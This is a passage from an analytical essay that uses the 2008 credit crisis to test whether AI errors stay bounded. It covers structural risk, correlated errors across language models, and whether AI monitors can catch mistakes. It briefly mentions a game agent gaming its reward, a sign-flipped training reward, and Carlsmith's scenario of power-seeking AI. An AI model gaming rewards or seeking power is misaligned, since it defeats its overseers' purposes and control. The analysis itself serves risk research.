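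The dispute is partly about vocabulary, and the definition used here avoids some of it by allowing an automation error to be somebody's fault. Byrnes's question about what the operators wanted is close to the test that worked best on the six models. But Krueger is right that neither "accident" nor "misuse" explains why so many people left a known error alone.

In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed structural risk as a third category alongside accident and misuse. A structural risk comes from the environment in which people compete, and the test is to imagine changing the behavior of one person or firm. If a more careful engineer would have prevented the harm, it was an accident. If stopping one malicious user would have prevented it, it was misuse. If the danger would have remained about the same, the cause is structural. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more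 useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. The category covers both how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives change the way people build and use it.

Three of the six models pass this test fairly clearly.

- **The Gaussian copula** is the best example. A bank that switched to a better model would have had trouble with its auditors and lost traders to its rivals, and the other banks would have carried on.
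- **The ratings of mortgage CDOs** fit nearly as well, because arrangers could choose their agency. Fitch had already lost most of its share of the business, and a stricter S&P might have lost its clients to Moody's. If all three agencies had raised their correlations together, the market would have been much smaller.
- **Mortgage scoring** fits because a lender who checked incomes lost customers to lenders who didn't, and a bank that sent back too many bad loans lost the next auction.

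The losses at AIG and UBS are closer to accidents. Goldman Sachs worked in the same market as UBS and reduced its exposure in time, so a firm could protect itself by being cautious. AIG's losses on its swaps would also have been much smaller if a few of its managers had hedged them in 2005. But AIG could not have changed the CDO boom on its own, since the boom continued after AIG stopped insuring new subprime deals. The boom was structural, as was the feedback loop between banks' value-at-risk limits.

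Moody's coding error was an accident, but a handful of people committed misconduct by hiding it. An honest committee could have ended the matter in January 2007.

However, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a guide that Krueger recommends, notes that the categories overlap. The copula's mistakes about joint defaults were model errors whether or not competition kept the model in use. A structural account explains why nobody corrected them, but they were still model errors, just as the Uber crash was still a failure of an automated car despite the pressure on the company's engineers.

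## Whether the crisis breaks the claim that automated errors stay bounded

Hardly anyone who writes about AI claims that automated errors have a strict upper limit. Shah and colleagues come closest, but their claim is about how likely severe harm is. They reason that ordinary safety engineering should work on an AI system's mistakes because no adversary is behind them. They also admit that such engineering has a good record partly because their definition of severe harm "is a very high bar."

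Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a related distinction between AI systems that seek power over people and technology that merely malfunctions. The damage from a nuclear meltdown "remains passive" because the contamination, though hard to clean up, doesn't actively resist cleanup. He thinks a system that wrongly cuts off a town's electricity during storms may do a lot of harm but doesn't threaten humanity's future. He never says, however, that passive damage has to be small.

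On the other side, Arnold and Toner list conditions that make accidents more likely and more severe: competitive pressure, complex systems, speeds too fast for people to intervene, untrained or distracted users, and many copies of one model in use at once. Bianchi and colleagues add that almost anyone can obtain an AI model, whereas few organizations can build a reactor. They conceded in early 2023 that the AI systems of the time were unlikely to cause severe destruction, and that few of them connected one model to another. The second point is now out of date, since companies routinely let models call other models and programs.

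The optimistic case is easier to test as an argument with premises.

1. An error becomes visible soon after it starts doing harm.
2. The harm stays with the firm or machine that made the error.
3. Different systems make different errors, so they rarely fail together.
4. Whoever notices the error can correct it before much more harm follows.
5. Nothing steers the error toward harm, so mistakes in one direction partly cancel mistakes in the other.

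Together these would keep every factor in a simple product small:

total harm = damage per day in one system × number of systems with the error × days until someone stops it.

Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute for 45 minutes. Investors lost an estimated $420 billion on mortgage CDOs issued over nine years, or about $90,000 a minute. The CDO losses were about 900 times as large as Knight's, though they built up at less than a hundredth of the rate.

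### The premises in 2008

People did notice the errors, but late, or in places where noticing had no effect. A program crash is obvious immediately, but a wrong forecast may not be. If an agency says that a bond has a 0.5 percent chance of defaulting within three years, nothing that happens in the first month can show that the true figure is 50 percent. The agencies used their CDO programs from 2001, and the losses that exposed the errors began in 2007. Until then, the good results looked like evidence that the programs worked.

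The harm also spread, because losses at a few heavily indebted banks and insurers helped cause a recession that cost many times what the CDOs lost.

The 2008 crisis does the most damage to the third premise. Suppose that ten banks each have a 10 percent chance of relying on a model with a ruinous flaw. If they built their models separately, the chance that all ten are ruined is 1 in 10 billion. If they all use the same model, it is 1 in 10. The expected number of ruined banks is one in both cases, so an observer who counts failures in an ordinary year can't easily tell the two situations apart. S&P wrongly assumed that mortgage bonds would mostly fail separately. Anyone who expects software errors to stay small because they are scattered is making the same assumption about software.

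Fixing a model also doesn't undo the decisions already made with it. A programmer can repair a model in an afternoon, but that does nothing for the bonds already sold based on the old version, and AIG could not get out of its swaps without paying for the losses. Ordinary software has this problem too. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and some airlines needed days to recover.

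The fifth premise fails because people searched for the errors. Imagine a rating program that is right on average, but whose estimates of pool losses have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. For an investor who bought pools at random, the errors would cancel out. But an arranger who compares 100 pools with market prices and submits the one whose losses the program underestimates most will get an underestimate of about 5 points. This selection makes the ratings badly biased even though the program is unbiased, and the bias grows as arrangers try more pools. The actual programs were already biased, and the search made their errors worse.

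Machine learning can do this searching without an arranger. Arnold and Toner describe systems that satisfy the letter of an instruction and defeat its purpose, such as a boat in a video game that learned to set itself on fire to earn points. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI reported that a coding error had flipped the sign of the reward they were using to train a language model. Training then optimized for the worst-rated text, and the resulting model wrote fluent obscenities. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the run had finished. The accident was tiny, since it ruined only one training run, but it shows that the errors caused by a bug inside an optimizer aren't necessarily random.

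### Why the largest loss so far is not a limit

Direct losses on mortgage CDOs alone were about 90 times what the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost in 1998, which was about $4.6 billion before fourteen banks and brokers rescued it. In 2006, the fund's loss was still among the largest that anyone had blamed on a financial model. A defender of the claim who treated it as roughly the worst case would have greatly underestimated the losses to come.

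Later failures can exceed the largest loss so far. If the process that produces failures doesn't change and n have happened, the next is as likely as any of the others to be the largest of the n + 1, so it breaks the record with probability 1/(n + 1). After 19 failures, that probability is 5 percent, and the chance that at least one of the next 19 breaks the old record is one-half. This holds for any distribution of losses, as long as ties are impossible. In practice the process does change, usually for the worse, because firms hand more money and more decisions to software. The CDO market, for example, grew about seventeenfold between 2000 and 2006.

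The size of a new record depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Losses from many kinds of disaster roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail. If a new loss breaks the record, the chance that it is at least ten times the old record is 10^(−α).

| α | Median size of a new record, relative to the old one | Average size | Chance that it is at least ten times as large |
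|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 1.6 times | 3 times | 3% |
| 1 | 2 times | infinite | 10% |

The essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* illustrates the problem with a fire insurer that takes in $2.5 million a month and faces claims of around N million dollars about once every N^1.5 months. It gives the insurer's expected profit as minus infinity, but that depends on how one reads the rule. If it means claims of N million *or more*, the tail exponent α is 1.5, and with a minimum claim of $1 million the average monthly claim is a finite $3 million. The insurer goes broke on either reading, but until then it makes a profit in about three months out of four, and its accounts for a typical year or two would show little sign of trouble. AIG's swaps earned money in much the same way until 2007.

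For disasters measured in deaths, the tail seems to be about as heavy as in the last row. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, a post that counts wars, famines, epidemics and similar events, finds that the frequency of events killing at least 1 percent of humanity is roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is the share killed. Eleven such events that lasted under a decade have happened since 1500, which implies a chance of about 2 percent a year, and events that kill 10 percent should be a tenth as frequent. Deaths cannot exceed the total population, but that limit is too high to be reassuring.

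A clean record is weak evidence for the same reason. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff lists inventions that once looked threatening, none of which wiped out humanity. From the longest version of his list, which has 81 entries judging by his figures, he estimates a 0.6 percent risk of extinction per invention. But even if the true risk were 5.5 percent, there would be a one in a hundred chance of 81 inventions without an extinction. And people can only examine such a record if humanity has survived.

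The result also depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the odds. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines and interprets his classes. Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it. He thinks comparing classes is still useful, because some are more plausible than others and because it shows which one a person must rely on to get a very high or very low number. He is least comfortable extrapolating from AI incidents so far, which he calls "tenuous and poor fit."

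How surprising 2008 looks also depends on what it is compared with. A loss in the trillions is unheard of for a software failure, but it has precedents among banking crises, and the 1930s were worse. Banking crises were the better comparison because the rating agencies had put their program in the middle of a banking system that could already collapse. The worst damage a flawed program can do depends less on the program than on what relies on it. A unit error can cause the loss of a spacecraft, and an error in the ratings that banks use to set their capital can contribute to a bank panic.

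### Other software failures on the same scale

The table compares the 2008 crisis with some well-documented software failures. The last column is the base-10 logarithm of the loss in dollars, so an increase of 1 means a loss ten times as large.

| Failure | Approximate loss | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | $125 million (the spacecraft) | 8.1 |
| First Ariane 5 rocket, 1996 | $370 million (with its cargo) | 8.6 |
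| Knight Capital, 2012 | $460 million | 8.7 |
| CPDO notes affected by Moody's coding error | at most $900 million | 9.0 |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | $5.4 billion | 9.7 |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2020 | about $20 billion, and 346 deaths | 10.3 |
| Mortgage CDOs, direct losses | $420 billion | 11.6 |
| The models' rough share of lost US output | $1.3–2.9 trillion | 12.1–12.5 |
| All US output lost in the crisis | $6–14 trillion | 12.8–13.1 |

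When all its costs are counted, the 2008 crisis was 300 to 700 times as costly as the 737 MAX failure and looks like a different kind of event. Its direct losses were only 21 times as large, a gap of 1.3 orders of magnitude. The 737 MAX failure was itself 1.6 orders of magnitude costlier than Knight Capital's. Measured by direct losses, the three failures are therefore spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, which is roughly what one would expect if large failures were rarer versions of small ones.

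The direct loss is the fairer figure to compare, because the other rows leave out most of the knock-on damage. The CrowdStrike figure, an estimate by the insurance firm Parametrix, covers only the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Lost output for 2008 is a different type of figure, and it includes the effects of a housing bust that would have happened even with good models. Without the roughly $130 billion that went to people who had bet against the bonds, the direct loss is $290 billion, still about 14 times that of the 737 MAX.

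None of the amounts are adjusted for inflation, and the list consists of famous cases, so it can't be used to estimate α. It also leaves out errors that people caught in time. The best known is the year 2000 problem, in which old programs stored years as two digits and would have confused 2000 with 1900. The consultancy Gartner estimated that worldwide repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion. Nearly every large organization shared the error, so the third premise failed there as well. Unlike in 2008, everybody knew the date on which the error would do harm, and no one could make money by leaving it in place.

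### What defenders can still say

One defense of the claim is that people adopted the models, profited from them and defended them against criticism. That would exclude part of the damage from automation error, but not the losses at AIG and UBS, where nobody seems to have wanted the wrong answer. Benmelech and Dlugosz count about $55 billion in write-downs on mortgage CDOs at the two firms, more than twice the cost of the 737 MAX failure. But both firms had relied on inflated ratings from agencies with worse motives, so even these losses were not purely honest errors.

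The reply also makes the claim narrower than its supporters need. If errors stay bounded only when no one has a reason to leave them alone, the claim covers research code and perhaps spacecraft. It may not cover most software that companies deploy at scale, because somebody usually profits from that software and may have a reason to leave its errors alone.

A stronger reply is that the damage was bounded because governments deliberately stopped the collapse with the rescues of autumn 2008, and output was growing again by 2010. If the claim is only that someone eventually stops an unintended failure before it destroys everything, the crisis supports it.

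But this is a much weaker claim than the one about bugs that users report and programmers fix. The losses were bounded somewhere in the trillions, and the bound came from outside the system that had failed. It depended on a central bank that could create as much money as its borrowers needed, and on officials who had whole weekends to negotiate while the markets were closed. Carlsmith's distinction favors the defenders here, because the losses of 2008 were passive in his sense. Mortgage bonds can't act to get around a rescue, which made the losses easier to contain.

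The third reply is that the harm should be measured in deaths, not dollars. People who worry about AI accidents usually have mass death or extinction in mind, and even a deep recession is neither. One study linked the recession to at least 10,000 additional suicides in Europe and North America. The post on historical catastrophes counts only events that killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity, which would have meant nearly 7 million people in 2008. Its 85 entries include 33 wars, 28 famines and 15 epidemics, but no technological accidents. Its author also looked at technological disasters and found much smaller death tolls.

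This reply seems right, since nothing about mortgage bonds makes it more likely that an AI error could kill a billion people. But the 2008 crisis does remove one reason for confidence, the belief that the size of unintended errors has a natural limit and that past errors show what it is. The post concludes that technology as such has not caused catastrophes on that scale, but that AI can copy itself, adapt quickly and coordinate, traits it shares with things that have caused them.

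At the fourth of six steps in Carlsmith's argument, AI systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage. The 2008 crisis did several times that much damage without any system seeking power. On his account, the real danger comes at the fifth step, when the damage keeps growing until people can't reverse it, and the crisis never reached that point.

### What carries over to AI

Shah and colleagues suggest four protections against AI mistakes: making the systems more capable, keeping them out of situations with extreme stakes, using "shields" that check an action before it happens, and deploying in stages. The rating models are a useful test case for these protections.

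Staged deployment would probably have failed, because a trial tests a system only against what happens during the trial. The agencies' programs were in effect deployed in stages, on a market that started small in 2001 and grew every year. They would have passed each stage, because house prices rose throughout. A more capable system might not have done much better, since it would have fitted the data from calm periods more closely. The estimate of 0.06 for the correlation between mortgage pools came from such data, and it was even further off than S&P's 0.3.

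A shield helps if it doesn't share the flaw it is meant to catch. AIG and UBS both had committees that could refuse a position, but they relied on the same ratings as everyone else. Bianchi and colleagues propose a screen, similar to a shield, that asks a person to confirm each operation in cars that combine self-driving software with a language model. The record of the rating committees suggests that this works only if the person wants the right answer.

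The remaining option, keeping software away from extreme stakes, would have worked. But nobody in 2001 would have said that a spreadsheet for rating bonds had extreme stakes. The stakes became extreme as banks, regulators and insurers came to depend on the results.

The biggest difference between AI and the risk models is how much time people may have to react. In 2008 people had more than a year between the first large losses and the worst of the panic, and they still didn't use it well. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI will speed up its own development, which would leave "very little calendar time" to notice and react to problems. They make this point about AI risk in general, not about mistakes, but their optimism about mistakes rests partly on people noticing and correcting them, which would be harder with less time. They answer that AI could take over some of the monitoring.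 Whether that works depends on the AI monitors making different errors from the systems they watch.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If there are four possible answers, two models choosing among the three wrong ones at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. If a bank buys its main model from one supplier and its checking model from another, the two models are therefore less independent than they seem.

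### Shared models in finance today

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that many firms might come to rely on the same few AI models or data sources. A shared weakness could then lead them all to misjudge the same risks and lend too much to the same borrowers, which the committee compared to the collective mispricing before 2008. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 75 percent of the firms that replied were already using AI. The three most common model suppliers accounted for 44 percent of those named. Only 2 percent of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions, so for now a person can usually step in, at least in principle.

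The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, raised the same concerns in November 2024. It listed dependence on a few outside suppliers and more correlated trading among the main ways AI could threaten the financial system. In October 2025 it published a report on how authorities could monitor these risks, which found that many authorities were still at an early stage of doing so and were short of data.

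Jon Danielsson, who had warned about value-at-risk in 2001, and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada have made the most detailed argument about speed. When a shock hits, each bank must choose whether to stay in the market or leave. Staying is profitable if the others stay, but if they run, the first to leave loses least. Human managers hesitate, call one another and wait for news, whereas AI systems trained on similar data may reach the same decision almost at once. If they all stay, they will calm the market faster than people would, but if they all run, a crisis that used to take days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. Danielsson and Uthemann want central banks to build their own AI systems and set up lending facilities that start automatically, because the old method of negotiating over a weekend would be too slow.

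This is theory so far, and one experiment points the other way. Two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025), had language models play a trading game that earlier researchers had used to study herding in people. Each player gets a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier players did. The models followed their own hints more consistently than people had and were less inclined to copy the crowd, which should make bubbles driven by imitation less likely. That offers less protection against what happened in 2008, when firms didn't need to copy each other because they had all started from the same ratings. Hints in the experiment differed from player to player, whereas ten banks that rent one model and feed it the same data would all be working from the same hint.

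In response to the crisis, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk in 2011. They defined model risk as the danger of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model output, which covers both coding errors and sound models used where they don't apply. They told banks to keep an inventory of their models, to check each model's theory as well as its results, and to arrange "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, have no stake in it and have enough standing to get it changed. Such people might have made a difference at UBS or Moody's. The regulators also warned that a bank's models can go wrong together if they rely on common assumptions or data. But the guidance dealt with each bank's own models, so ten banks could each follow it carefully and still end up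 with the same flaw.
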